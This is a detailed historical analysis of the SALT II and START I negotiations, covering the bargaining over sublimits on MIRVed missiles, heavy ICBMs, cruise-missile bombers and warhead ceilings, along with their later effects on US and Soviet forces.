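Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva in May. *167. Editorial Note*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records Gromyko calling the March proposals one-sided and complaining that Washington had commented on the talks "with lightning speed". But the two men found a way to continue negotiating. A treaty lasting until 1985 would contain the Vladivostok limits, and a shorter-term protocol would cover the questions they could not yet settle permanently. Gromyko also agreed to lower the total from 2,400 to 2,250.

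The Americans now asked for less. They wanted limits of 2,160 in total, 1,200 on MIRVed missiles and, for the three years of the protocol, 190 on heavy MIRVed missiles. Bombers with cruise missiles would have a limit of 250, outside the MIRV limit. *176. Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* summarizes these terms for Carter.

Moscow still refused any special limit on heavy missiles, arguing that the two sides had settled the matter at Vladivostok. At a White House committee meeting on 7 June, Vance urged his colleagues to hold to a limit of 190, according to a summary released by the CIA (1977). The committee also discussed whether freezing the conversion of silos for the lighter SS-17 and SS-19 could be another way to slow the growth of the Soviet threat to American silos.

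By the end of August Carter's advisers had two more options. One replaced the limit on heavy missiles with a limit of 700 on all MIRVed ICBMs, so that Moscow would not have to accept a rule aimed at one type of missile. The other put MIRVed ICBMs and bombers with cruise missiles under a joint limit of 750 to 800, which would partly meet the Soviet demand to count the bombers.

*177. Memorandum From Vice President Mondale to President Carter* objected to the joint limit because it would constrain the United States more than the Soviet Union. American bombers needed cruise missiles to get past Soviet air defences, so they would count towards the limit. New Soviet bombers would not count, because the United States had almost no air defences and they could do without cruise missiles. Under a limit of 750, if the United States built 250 bombers with cruise missiles, it would have room for only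 500 of its 550 Minuteman IIIs, while the Soviet Union could have 750 ICBMs.

Mondale preferred to drop the sublimits on land-based missiles and rely on the ceiling of 1,200 for all MIRVed missiles. American analysts thought the Soviet Union was preparing to build about 400 MIRVed submarine missiles. If it did, the ceiling would limit it to about 800 MIRVed ICBMs, much as a sublimit would. Carter liked the idea and wrote on the memorandum that "simplicity is a major attraction for me".

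The plan depended on a forecast of how the Soviet Union would use its freedom to mix. Mondale admitted that the Soviet Union might build more ICBMs and fewer submarine missiles, although the CIA thought this unlikely. A written sublimit would remove that risk. By the third week of September Vance was asking for a sublimit of 800, the number analysts expected under the ceiling alone.

On 22 September Gromyko offered 820, without explaining the extra 20. His conditions were that Washington drop the question of heavy missiles and that each bomber with cruise missiles count as one MIRVed missile.

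The limit of 820 was worth more to Washington than it seems, because of a dispute over 120 silos near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine. They looked like silos for the MIRVed SS-19 but held the older SS-11, which did not have MIRVs. In August Carter had been willing to leave them out of the count for three years, on conditions set out in *174. Memorandum From President Carter to Vice President Mondale*. On 27 September Gromyko agreed to count all of them within the 820. He called this a painful concession and said that American satellites could tell the silos apart perfectly well. If the SS-11s stayed in place, the limit would leave room for only 700 missiles that actually had MIRVs, the same number as in the American option of August.

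The September bargain gave the Americans roughly half of the reduction in Soviet warheads they had sought in May, assuming that each SS-18 carried ten warheads and every other MIRVed ICBM carried six. The 920 missiles that analysts expected without a sublimit would have carried about 6,750 warheads. The American position of May would have allowed 190 heavy missiles and 610 others, with about 5,560 warheads. The September bargain allowed 308 heavy missiles and 512 others, with about 6,150. But the limit of 190 would have lasted only three years, while the September limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs would last until 1985.

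### Bombers under the 1,320

Carter accepted the main terms on 23 September. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), he agreed to set aside the issue of heavy missiles, leaving the Soviet Union its 308, and accepted the 820 sublimit. He also agreed to count bombers with cruise missiles under the Vladivostok limit of 1,320.

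The United States had been asking for a limit of 1,200 on MIRVed missiles alone. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the Vladivostok limit of 1,320 and count bombers with cruise missiles towards it. Carter combined the two numbers by proposing a limit of 1,320 on missiles and bombers together, of which no more than 1,200 could be missiles. This would replace one Vladivostok limit with two and reserve 120 places for bombers.

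On 27 September, Gromyko proposed a limit of 1,250 instead of 1,200. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian's *184. Memorandum of Conversation*, Carter replied that the treaty would be equal in every respect except heavy missiles, where the Soviet Union had a significant advantage. He said that the 120 bombers would help to balance that advantage, and that he needed them to persuade Congress and the public that the treaty was fair. The Soviet Union could also use the 120 places, but the Americans were much more likely to fill them. With a limit of 1,250, only 70 would have remained.

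Gromyko did not say why he wanted 50 more missiles, but the Soviet submarine programme may explain it. If the Soviet Union built all 820 of its MIRVed ICBMs, the American figure of 1,200 would leave room for 380 submarine missiles, slightly fewer than the 400 that American analysts expected, while the Soviet figure of 1,250 would leave room for 430. The limit of 1,200 would eventually bind the United States as well. It had 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons, and each Trident submarine would add 24 missiles. The sixth submarine would bring the total to 1,190 and the seventh to 1,214, so Mondale expected the United States to start giving up older missiles when the seventh was launched in 1983.

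In October the Americans were still asking for a limit of 1,200 on MIRVed missiles and a total of 2,160. In *186. Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski told the delegation in Geneva that the United States would accept the sublimits of 820 and 1,320 only if the two sides also settled the other totals and Moscow counted the 120 disputed silos. The final treaty used the American figure of 1,200 for MIRVed missiles and the Soviet figure of 2,250 for the total. Accepting the higher total was a small concession for Washington, since Time magazine put the number of American weapons then deployed at about 2,150.

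### The argument over the 308

Washington's case for cutting the heavy missiles had several steps, which Vance and Carter set out at different times in 1977:

1. Heavy missiles had the throw weight to do the most damage. Carter told Gromyko that they were three times as destructive as any American missile.
2. The Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on these missiles, and doing so faster than Washington had expected.
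3. Large numbers of warheads on fast missiles could destroy American silos in a first strike. Cruise missiles could not do the same to Soviet silos, because they were slow and easy to identify in flight.
4. The United States had no such missiles, and the treaty would not let it build any.
5. The Soviet Union should therefore reduce its heavy force or allow the United States an advantage elsewhere.

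The third step is the most important, and the numbers partly support it. With ten warheads each, 308 SS-18s would carry 3,080, well above the 2,108 needed to aim two at every American silo. A force of 190 would carry 1,900 and a force of 150 would carry 1,500, so either cut would have left the SS-18s unable to do this alone. But the Soviet Union also had lighter missiles, including the SS-19, and under the American position of May it could still have put about 3,660 warheads on them. A limit on heavy missiles could have protected the silos only if it came with a much tighter limit on the others. The March proposal included both, but it would still have allowed 3,900 warheads in all.

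Moscow answered that its heavy missiles were an established part of its force. The United States had accepted their number in 1972, and at Vladivostok Ford had stopped trying to limit how many could have MIRVs. Gromyko told Carter that the Soviet Union could retreat no further, and quoted a wartime saying that "there is no land behind the Volga". He also denied that Moscow intended to strike first and accused American politicians of using the missiles to frighten the public into paying for more weapons.

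Gromyko was right about the history. Carter referred to the 1972 agreement when he accepted the 308. Carter's complaint about the speed of Soviet work on MIRVs was also weak, because the Vladivostok accord allowed that work. But a weapon is not safe just because an earlier agreement allowed it, and Gromyko's promise about Soviet intentions would have done little to reassure Americans who worried about what the missiles could do in a crisis.

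The final treaty kept the 1972 rules on silos and also banned mobile launchers for heavy missiles. The same rules applied to both countries, but they preserved what each already had, which was 308 heavy launchers for the Soviet Union and none for the United States. The Americans had the Titan II, a large single-warhead missile from the 1960s, but their proposals covered only "modern" large missiles and so excluded it. When Carter showed Gromyko a set of model missiles in September 1977, Gromyko pointed to the Titan and called it the most terrifying of all.

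Critics of the treaty, including Senator Jackson and Edward Rowny, objected to the Soviet advantage in throw weight. Rowny, an army general, had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and retired in 1979 to oppose the treaty. In an interview published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers as *Edward L. Rowny*, he said that the Soviet monopoly on heavy missiles had given Moscow about 6,000 ICBM warheads to America's 2,000, and three and a half times the throw weight.

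The monopoly explains only part of that gap. The SS-18s carried about half of the 6,000 warheads, so without them the Soviet Union would still have had about 3,000. Rowny himself said the gap also existed because the United States had put few warheads on its ICBMs. The treaty allowed it to add more, since each side could deploy one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads, as many as an SS-18. Rowny's point about throw weight is harder to answer, because no American missile allowed by the treaty could lift as much as an SS-18.

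Christman, who supported the treaty, thought that by the time SALT II began, negotiators had little chance of removing the threat to silos. A missile's accuracy depends on its gyroscopes, onboard computers and the shape of its warheads. American satellites and listening posts could not monitor these, so the two sides could limit only what they could check, such as the number of launchers and the size of missiles.

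## What the SALT II limits allowed and prevented, 1979–1986

SALT II capped the number of launchers and bombers each side could have, and the number of warheads or cruise missiles each launcher or bomber could carry. Both kinds of limit in the table come from the treaty text published by the American Presidency Project.

| What the treaty limited | Limit |
|---|---|
| All ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 on entry into force, 2,250 from 1 January 1981 |
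| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km | 1,320 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |
| Launchers of heavy ICBMs | No new ones, whether by construction or conversion |
| Warheads on existing MIRVed ICBMs | SS-18: 10; SS-19: 6; SS-17: 4; Minuteman III: 3 |
| Warheads on the one new type of light ICBM | 10 |
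| Warheads on an SLBM | 14 |
| Long-range cruise missiles on bombers | An average of 28 per equipped bomber, and at most 20 on existing types |

Each side had until 31 December 1981 to finish scrapping whatever exceeded the lower ceiling of 2,250. The protocol on mobile ICBMs and on land- and sea-based cruise missiles expired the same day. Christman thought this timing a subtle gain for Washington, because Moscow could not hold back its reductions to get better terms on cruise missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) wrongly dates the lower ceiling to 1 January 1985, which would have left it in force for only a year before the treaty expired.

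The ban on new heavy launchers depended on how large a missile had to be to count as heavy. The two sides had not agreed on a definition in 1972, so the American delegation announced that it would treat as heavy any missile much larger than the biggest light missile then in service, the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a paper critical of the talks, the Soviet delegation never accepted this definition, and the SS-19 that went into SS-11 silos had a volume of about 100 cubic metres.

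SALT II ended the argument by making the SS-19 the largest permitted light missile. It also limited any increase in a silo's volume to 32 percent, the result of widening its diameter alone by 15 percent. Under the looser wording of 1972, a side could have claimed the right to increase both diameter and depth by 15 percent, which would have increased the volume by 52 percent.

The warhead caps applied to flight tests, which the other side could monitor, as well as to deployed missiles. During a test, a missile could make no more release manoeuvres than its permitted number of warheads, and a manoeuvre counted even if it released nothing. Neither side could fit an existing type of MIRVed missile with warheads lighter than the lightest it had already tested on that type, which made it harder to leave room for extra warheads. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads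 but promised to deploy no more than three.

### Counting by type

SALT II classified launchers as MIRVed by type, regardless of what each one held. Once a side had tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, including those that carried only one. If a silo held or fired a MIRVed missile, all silos of that type counted as MIRVed too.

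This rule deliberately overcounted, so uncertainty about a missile's warheads worked against its owner. Podvig's archive figures for 1979 include 30 SS-18s with a single 20-megaton warhead, all of which counted toward the limit of 820.

The hardest case was the two missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. According to an American intelligence estimate released by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, they had 120 SS-11 launchers in October 1972, possibly meant for targets in Europe. By the autumn of 1976 they had 180 launchers, all of the type Americans associated with the SS-19. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Iklé told Kissinger that some held SS-11s and some SS-19s, but that there was no hard evidence of the mix. Soviet negotiators had just agreed to count every SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launcher elsewhere, but they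 wanted an exception for these two fields, where they said most of the missiles did not have MIRVs.

An exception would have weakened the rule in the one place where it was hard to apply. Gromyko gave up the exception in September 1977, and the treaty includes every launcher in both areas. To keep the problem from recurring, the treaty also required that any silo built or converted after its entry into force show from the outside whether it was for MIRVed missiles.

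The rule gave the Soviet Union a reason to put MIRVed missiles in the disputed silos, since those silos counted against the MIRV limit anyway, and it may have done so. Podvig's figures show 120 missiles of one SS-11 variant in 1978 and none in 1984. The matching number suggests, but does not prove, that these were the missiles at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

### Which mixes the treaty allowed

Write x for MIRVed ICBMs, y for MIRVed SLBMs and z for bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The three sublimits were:

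x ≤ 820
x + y ≤ 1,200
x + y + z ≤ 1,320

A side with 820 MIRVed ICBMs could also have 380 MIRVed SLBMs and 120 cruise-missile bombers. Under the overall ceiling of 2,250, it could then have another 930 single-warhead missiles and other bombers. The table shows whether the limits allowed this mix and five others.

| MIRVed ICBMs | MIRVed SLBMs | Cruise-missile bombers | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
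| 820 | 380 | 120 | Yes, and every sublimit is full |
| 550 | 650 | 120 | Yes, with 270 ICBM places used at sea |
| 550 | 496 | 274 | Yes, with 154 missile places used for bombers |
| 820 | 300 | 200 | Yes, with 80 missile places used for bombers |
| 900 | 300 | 120 | No, 80 ICBMs too many |
| 820 | 430 | 70 | No, 50 missiles too many |

The sublimits allowed mixing in only one direction. A side with fewer than 820 MIRVed ICBMs could use the spare places for submarine missiles or bombers, but neither side could exceed 820, however few submarine missiles and bombers it had. A side below 820 could add MIRVed ICBMs, but because the treaty banned new fixed silos, it would have had to convert existing ones or, once the protocol expired, build mobile launchers.

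The United States had 1,046 MIRVed missiles, so it could have put cruise missiles on 274 bombers under SALT II. John Lehman, a critic of the treaty who later became Reagan's navy secretary, overlooked this flexibility. He complained that the treaty allowed cruise missiles on only 120 B-52s, when planners had wanted them on about 250. He is quoted in Barlow's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (1979), a Heritage Foundation collection of quotations from both sides of the debate. The figure of 120 applied to a side with a full 1,200 MIRVed missiles. The number of bombers allowed to carry cruise missiles would have fallen later, as missiles on new Trident submarines used up more of the shared limit.

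Each missile or bomber under the 1,320 limit counted as one, however many warheads it carried. If the United States had replaced 100 Minuteman IIIs with 100 B-52s carrying 20 cruise missiles each, it would have gone from 300 warheads to 2,000 without raising its count under the limit. The treaty thus made it attractive to replace fast missiles with slow bombers, even if that meant more warheads in total.

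### Which limits were binding

When Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty, each government declared how many weapons it had. The table compares those numbers with the limits.

| Limit | American force, June 1979 | Soviet force, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,250 in total | 2,283 (33 over) | 2,504 (254 over) |
| 1,320 MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | 1,049 (271 under) | 752 (568 under) |
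| 1,200 MIRVed missiles | 1,046 (154 under) | 752 (448 under) |
| 820 MIRVed ICBMs | 550 (270 under) | 608 (212 under) |

Only the overall ceiling would have forced either side to scrap anything. The Soviet Union would have had to give up a tenth of its delivery vehicles, and Vance said in St. Louis that these would be the first agreed reductions of the nuclear age. The United States was 33 over the ceiling, but that figure overstates its excess because the treaty counted bombers in storage.

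Edward Luttwak, a military analyst who opposed the treaty, replied that the Soviet Union would lose nothing of value because it could meet the ceiling by retiring primitive missiles and decrepit bombers from the 1950s. Podvig's figures support him on the missiles. From 1980 to 1984, the Soviet Union kept 100 SS-11s in their silos without warheads, and each silo still counted as a delivery vehicle.

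The sublimits allowed growth, so it mattered how soon launcher numbers would reach them. The two governments had also agreed on figures for 1 November 1978, when the Soviet Union had 576 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs. It added 32 in the next seven and a half months. At that pace, about 51 a year, it would have reached the 820 sublimit in the second half of 1983.

SALT II's limit of 820 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs was very probably binding by 1984. In Podvig's figures for that year, the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, 360 SS-19s and 150 SS-17s, or 818 launchers of MIRVed types, and the total was the same in 1985 and 1986. Hundreds of older SS-11s remained in silos that the Soviet Union could have converted for newer missiles, as it had converted others in the 1970s. It would be a remarkable coincidence if Soviet planners had stopped two short of the limit only because they wanted no more, though that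 is possible.

In the United States, the limits of 1,200 and 1,320 constrained the submarine and bomber programmes, but the limit of 820 did not matter.

### The charge of 6,152 warheads

The day after SALT II was signed, the conservative columnist Phyllis Schlafly set out to check a statement by Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, that the treaty limited the number of warheads the Soviet Union could aim at American forces. According to her account in *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, a Pentagon spokesman could not point to any such provision but argued that a limit followed from the rules on launchers.

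The spokesman was right that one can work out a number. With 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, the Soviet Union would have filled its 820 places:

308 × 10 + 512 × 6 = 3,080 + 3,072 = 6,152 warheads

SALT II's limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs was far too high to protect the 1,054 American silos. It allowed the Soviet Union almost six warheads for each silo. To keep that number below two, a treaty would have had to allow no more than 351 MIRVed ICBMs with six warheads each, and no SS-18s.

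The Soviet Union could have had 8,200 warheads under the limits, rather than 6,152, if it had filled the other 512 places with its one new type of light ICBM, at ten warheads each. But it had no such missile ready, and its first ten-warhead light ICBM, the SS-24, did not enter service until 1987.

The actual force was smaller. In 1984 the missiles in the Soviet Union's 818 launchers carried about 5,500 warheads, because the SS-17 carried only four and 30 of the SS-18s carried one each. That was still more than five warheads per American silo, and the Soviet total on MIRVed ICBMs had risen from just over 3,000 in 1978–79.

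Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, objected mainly to this kind of growth. In Barlow's collection, he predicted that from the start of 1978 to the end of 1985, Soviet launchers would fall from about 2,500 to 2,250, while Soviet warheads would double and American warheads would rise by half. He also expected the Soviet ability to destroy hardened targets to grow tenfold.

Nitze was roughly right about the number of ICBM warheads, but his claims about what they could do were weaker. In 1981 American intelligence thought that a well-executed Soviet attack with two warheads per Minuteman silo could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos. Podvig's archive data show that this was an overestimate.

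### What the Soviet Union might have built

The treaty's defenders argued that without a limit there would be more than 820 missiles. Vance and George Seignious, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave forecasts for 1985, and Lehman answered with lower ones. Barlow's collection includes all of these forecasts.

| | Treaty limit | Seignious and Vance, without limits | Lehman, without limits |
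|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,250 | 3,000 | 2,450–2,550 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | up to 1,700 | about 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | more than 1,100 | no more than 900 |

Lehman thought Soviet military spending was already so high that the treaty allowed Moscow everything it could afford. By his figures, the limit on all MIRVed missiles would have changed nothing, and the limit on MIRVed ICBMs would have removed at most 80 missiles, which would have carried 480 warheads at six each. By Seignious's figures, the limit removed at least 280 missiles and 1,680 warheads.

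Lehman was wrong to expect that the Soviet Union would keep 200 to 300 old SS-7s and SS-8s if there were no treaty. Podvig's figures account for all 1,398 ICBM launchers that the Soviet Union declared in 1979 and include no SS-7s or SS-8s, so it had none left to keep.

On MIRVed ICBMs, though, Lehman was probably closer to the truth than Seignious. If the Soviet Union had kept adding 51 launchers a year, it would have had about 940 at the end of 1985, some 120 more than the treaty allowed. This estimate rests on less than eight months of data, and Moscow might have sped up if it had expected no limit. But it is close to the 920 that American analysts forecast in 1977. A reduction of 120 missiles, or 720 warheads, was worth having, but it did little to make American silos safer.

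The caps on warheads per missile may have mattered more than the caps on launchers. Christman noted that some estimates of the SS-18's potential went as high as 40 warheads. At that number, the 308 heavy missiles could have carried 12,320 warheads, four times what the treaty permitted on them. Podvig reports that some American intelligence projections had the Soviet Union reaching 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s.

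It is hard to know how much of this the treaty prevented. A missile with 40 warheads would have had to carry very small ones, and the new version of the SS-18 that entered service in 1988 still had ten, so Soviet designers may never have wanted more. Even if the Soviet Union would have stopped at ten anyway, a firm limit was still of some use to American planners, because they no longer had to prepare for the worst estimates. Brown told senators that the strategic forces the United States planned for 1980–85 would cost about $50 billion with the treaty, and $60–80 billion if Washington had to match an unlimited Soviet force.

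### Observance without ratification

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate four days after signing it. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. The Senate never approved it. Carter and Brezhnev each said he would keep to its terms as long as the other did. Reagan's administration announced in 1981 that it would not ratify the treaty, but in 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut it if Moscow showed equal restraint. The dates are from *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit.

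This informal arrangement preserved the sublimits better than the ceiling. The Soviet Union was still within all three sublimits at the end of 1989, but it never went down to the ceiling of 2,250. In 1990 its defence ministry reported 2,484 delivery vehicles and treated 2,504, the number it had declared in 1979, as its maximum. The United States put the Soviet total at 2,580. A likely reason is that the sublimits only required the Soviet Union to stop building at a certain point, while the ceiling required it to destroy weapons under a treaty that had no legal force.

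In January 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking several of the treaty's other rules, including by encrypting the data its missiles sent back during flight tests. Christman had warned of this in 1979. The treaty banned encryption only when it impeded verification, and he doubted that Americans could tell whether data they could not read was relevant to the treaty. The Soviet Union replied with its own charges, including that the United States was getting around the treaty by deploying cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles in Europe.

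Reagan renewed his promise to observe the SALT II limits in June 1985 and abandoned it on 27 May 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he cited Soviet encryption of missile test data, the size of the Soviet force and the SS-25, which Washington considered a second new type of ICBM where the treaty allowed one. None of these breached the MIRV sublimits. The SS-25 carried a single warhead, so it counted only towards the overall total.

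Reagan offered two simpler limits in place of the treaty's. The United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles than the Soviet Union, or more warheads on ballistic missiles. Both limits were totals without sublimits, and neither mentioned the cruise missiles that the United States was then adding to its bombers.

The United States passed the limit of 1,320 on 28 November 1986, when its 131st cruise-missile bomber brought the total to 1,321. NTI's chronology lists the event under 1985, but this must be a mistake, because Reagan was still observing the limits that year. It also gives 130 as the number of cruise-missile bombers the limit allowed, which implies that the United States had 1,190 MIRVed missiles. Washington could have stayed within the limit by retiring one Minuteman, so the breach was more a political decision than a military need.

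A week later the Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being. In 1987 Congress and the administration agreed to stay within the sublimits on missiles, despite Reagan's strong opposition. The House of Representatives voted in 1988 to write all three sublimits into law, but the Senate did not. At the end of 1989 the United States was 61 over the limit of 1,320. In 1990 it had 1,985 delivery vehicles in total, 265 below the ceiling.

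## Sublimits in the START negotiations, 1982–1991

The two governments began negotiating a replacement for SALT II while still observing its limits. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) opened in June 1982, a few weeks after Reagan proposed cutting ballistic missile warheads by about a third and basing no more than half of the rest on land. The talks broke off in late 1983 in a dispute over new American missiles in Europe. They resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader, and produced the START I treaty in July 1991.

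### Counting warheads as well as launchers

SALT II counted a missile as one launcher however many warheads it carried, so its limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs allowed up to 8,200 warheads. The Washington Post's *START Treaty Will impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (1990) quotes Richard Burt, then the chief American negotiator, as saying that the earlier agreements "actually permitted both sides to build up their arms". By his count, Soviet offensive nuclear weapons had quadrupled since the early 1970s and American ones had doubled.

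START kept a ceiling on delivery vehicles and added one on warheads. A missile with ten warheads counted as ten under the warhead ceiling, and a missile with one counted as one. This let a sublimit cap the weapons that worried American officials, not just their silos. A limit of 3,300 ICBM warheads allows the same number whether a country puts them on 330 missiles with ten each or 550 with six. Such a limit also rewards a country for spreading its warheads over more missiles, which makes each missile a less attractive target.

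Satellites could not count the warheads, so negotiators needed another method. In December 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, proposed counting each type of missile by the number of warheads in its flight tests. Admiral Howe, an American negotiator, wanted the treaty to list a number for each type and let inspectors check it. He said a Soviet inspector might pick tube number 8 on an American submarine, and the Americans would take out the missile and show him what it carried. Akhromeyev warned that a side that had tested a missile with 14 warheads but deployed it with ten could quickly add the other four if relations soured. The exchange is in the Office of the Historian's record of the talks.

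START I used both methods. It listed a number of warheads for each existing missile type, allowed inspections and banned tests with more warheads than the listed number. A new type would count as carrying the highest number its owner had tested on it. Most new types also had a minimum, calculated by dividing 40 percent of the missile's throw weight by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it. A new missile with a throw weight of 4,000 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 190 kilograms would count as carrying at least eight warheads, even if its owner had tested it with only four.

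### Reykjavik and the totals of 1,600 and 6,000

In November 1985 the United States proposed a limit of 4,500 warheads on ballistic missiles, with no more than 3,000 on ICBMs and no more than 1,500 on heavy ICBMs. It also proposed a separate limit of 1,500 long-range cruise missiles on bombers. Paul Nitze, who had criticized SALT II and was now Reagan's arms control adviser, took nearly the same figures to the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where he and Akhromeyev led a working group that met through the night. The Soviet record is *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986).

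Akhromeyev had brought a proposal from Gorbachev to halve every category of weapon on each side. It would have cut American ICBMs from about 1,020 to 510 and Soviet ICBMs from 1,398 to 699. Max Kampelman, another American negotiator, objected that the results would be unequal. "Quite correct," Akhromeyev replied. Halving everything would have kept both forces in their existing proportions, including the Soviet lead in ICBMs. Nitze refused to discuss unequal levels.

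Nitze proposed equal totals of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, with sublimits inside both, including one of 350 heavy bombers for each side. Akhromeyev said that the Soviet Union did not plan to build that many bombers and asked whether it could use the unused bomber allowance for missiles. Nitze agreed, so a side with 200 bombers could have 1,400 missiles.

Akhromeyev then asked whether the same was true of warheads. Nitze told him that this was correct "on the whole", but later called his answer a slip of the tongue. Missile warheads would be limited to 4,500 and cruise missiles to 1,500. Since these two limits added up to exactly 6,000, a side with only 500 cruise missiles could have had at most 5,000 warheads. Akhromeyev rejected this and said that each side should decide how to divide its 6,000. Brezhnev had taken the same position on MIRVs in 1974.

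After a break to consult Gorbachev, Akhromeyev accepted equal totals. He also offered to reduce Soviet heavy missiles in place of sublimits. Nitze replied that negotiators would still have to work out sublimits later. The summit failed because of a dispute over missile defence. But Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from 1989, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) that the Reykjavik figures became the framework of the treaty, although neither side had officially agreed to them.

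The Americans then raised their sublimits a little. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of *NSDD 256*, the later American negotiating instructions, gives the new figures. The table compares them with the Soviet position of December 1987 and the final treaty.

| Warheads on | US, October 1986 | US, after Reykjavik | Soviet Union, December 1987 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
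| ICBMs and SLBMs together | 4,500 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 4,900 |
| ICBMs | 3,000 | 3,300 | 3,300, with the same limit for SLBMs | none |
| Heavy ICBMs (the American limits also covered some others) | 1,500 | 1,650 | 1,540 | 1,540 |

### Washington, December 1987

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Washington from 7 to 10 December 1987. On the morning of 9 December, Akhromeyev handed Nitze a revised draft. It set a ceiling of 5,100 on ICBM and SLBM warheads together, and a further limit of 3,300 on "ICBM and SLBM warheads". Someone had crossed out the "and" in the second limit and written "or", so that the 3,300 would apply to each kind of missile separately.

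Nitze said the United States would prefer a ceiling of 4,800 warheads to one of 5,100, but its main problem was the further limit of 3,300. He asked Akhromeyev to take out the words "or SLBM warheads", "so that there would be freedom to mix". Under a ceiling of 4,800, that change would have let a country put all 4,800 warheads on submarines but no more than 3,300 on land. Kissinger's advisers had called a similar idea "freedom to mix to sea" in 1974.

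Akhromeyev suggested removing the limit of 3,300 warheads, but Nitze wanted to keep it for ICBMs. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Akhromeyev answered that this was a matter of the two sides' rights, not of substance, and that the Soviet Union would not exceed 3,300 ICBM warheads in any event. He asked why the Soviet side should accept the sublimits the Americans proposed if the Americans would not accept one on submarine warheads. He pointed out that Moscow had already agreed to express its cut to 154 heavy missiles as a limit of 1,540 warheads to meet American concerns.

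Nitze saw no inequality, because the 3,300 limit would apply to American ICBMs too. Ronald Lehman, an American START negotiator (not the John Lehman who had criticised SALT II), added that a country with no plans to exceed a limit should have no difficulty accepting it. He said SALT I and SALT II had also used sublimits. Akhromeyev conceded that the Americans might be right "in formal legal terms", but said the limit would in practice be a Soviet concession, because the two forces were so different. Nitze replied that the United States would have to change its forces as well.

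Akhromeyev was right about the practical effect. Under the Congressional Budget Office's 1978 projections, a limit of 3,300 ICBM warheads would have halved the Soviet number and left the American number unchanged. The limit he wanted on submarine warheads would have constrained the United States. A Trident submarine carried 24 missiles, each counted as eight warheads, for a total of 192. A limit of 3,300 submarine warheads would therefore have allowed 17 full submarines, one fewer than the US Navy eventually built.

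Lehman's argument had some force, because Akhromeyev was defending a right he said Moscow would not use. But Schlesinger had done the same in 1974 when he argued for equal totals.

The two sides settled throw weight more easily that morning. Akhromeyev had offered to record a Soviet cut of about 50 percent in a unilateral statement. Lehman proposed making the resulting Soviet level a ceiling for both countries. Akhromeyev did not object, although only the Soviet Union would have to reduce anything.

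By that evening the draft gave the ceiling on missile warheads only as a "number to be agreed". Nitze asked if the Soviets were ready to choose one between 4,800 and 5,100, and Akhromeyev said they were not. Akhromeyev accepted that the Americans could bring up the ICBM limit again later, according to the Office of the Historian's record of the session. The talks deadlocked at half past midnight over sea-launched cruise missiles and missile defence. Nitze and Akhromeyev were still meeting at noon the next day, and Reagan and Gorbachev discussed regional conflicts while they waited, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit. The joint statement issued that day (Reagan Library, 1987) set the ceiling at 4,900 but did not mention a limit on ICBM warheads.

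Nitze tried again in March 1988. He told the Soviet negotiator Aleksey Obukhov that the United States had dropped its limit of 1,650 and would consider other ways to record the Soviet intention to stay below 3,300, since it needed something to show the Senate. Obukhov made two offers, according to the Office of the Historian. Moscow would accept 3,300 for ICBMs if the same number applied to SLBMs and a limit of 1,100 applied to bomber weapons, or each side could choose its own ratio of ICBM to SLBM warheads. Howe said he was disappointed because Moscow seemed to be moving backwards. In May, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on preparations for the Moscow summit, Reagan signed a directive that still called for a legally binding limit of 3,300, but the final treaty did not include one.

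### Who wanted freedom to mix?

In a common account of these negotiations, Moscow wanted freedom to mix and Washington wanted sublimits. The table shows what each government wanted in 1987 and 1988.

| Weapon | Side with the advantage | Side that wanted a separate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on ICBMs | Soviet Union | United States |
| Warheads on SLBMs | United States | Soviet Union |
| Weapons on bombers | United States | Soviet Union |
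| Sea-launched cruise missiles | United States | Soviet Union |

In every row, the side with the advantage opposed the limit that the other side wanted. Nazarkin writes that many of the difficulties arose because each side wanted to use the differences between the two forces in its own favour.

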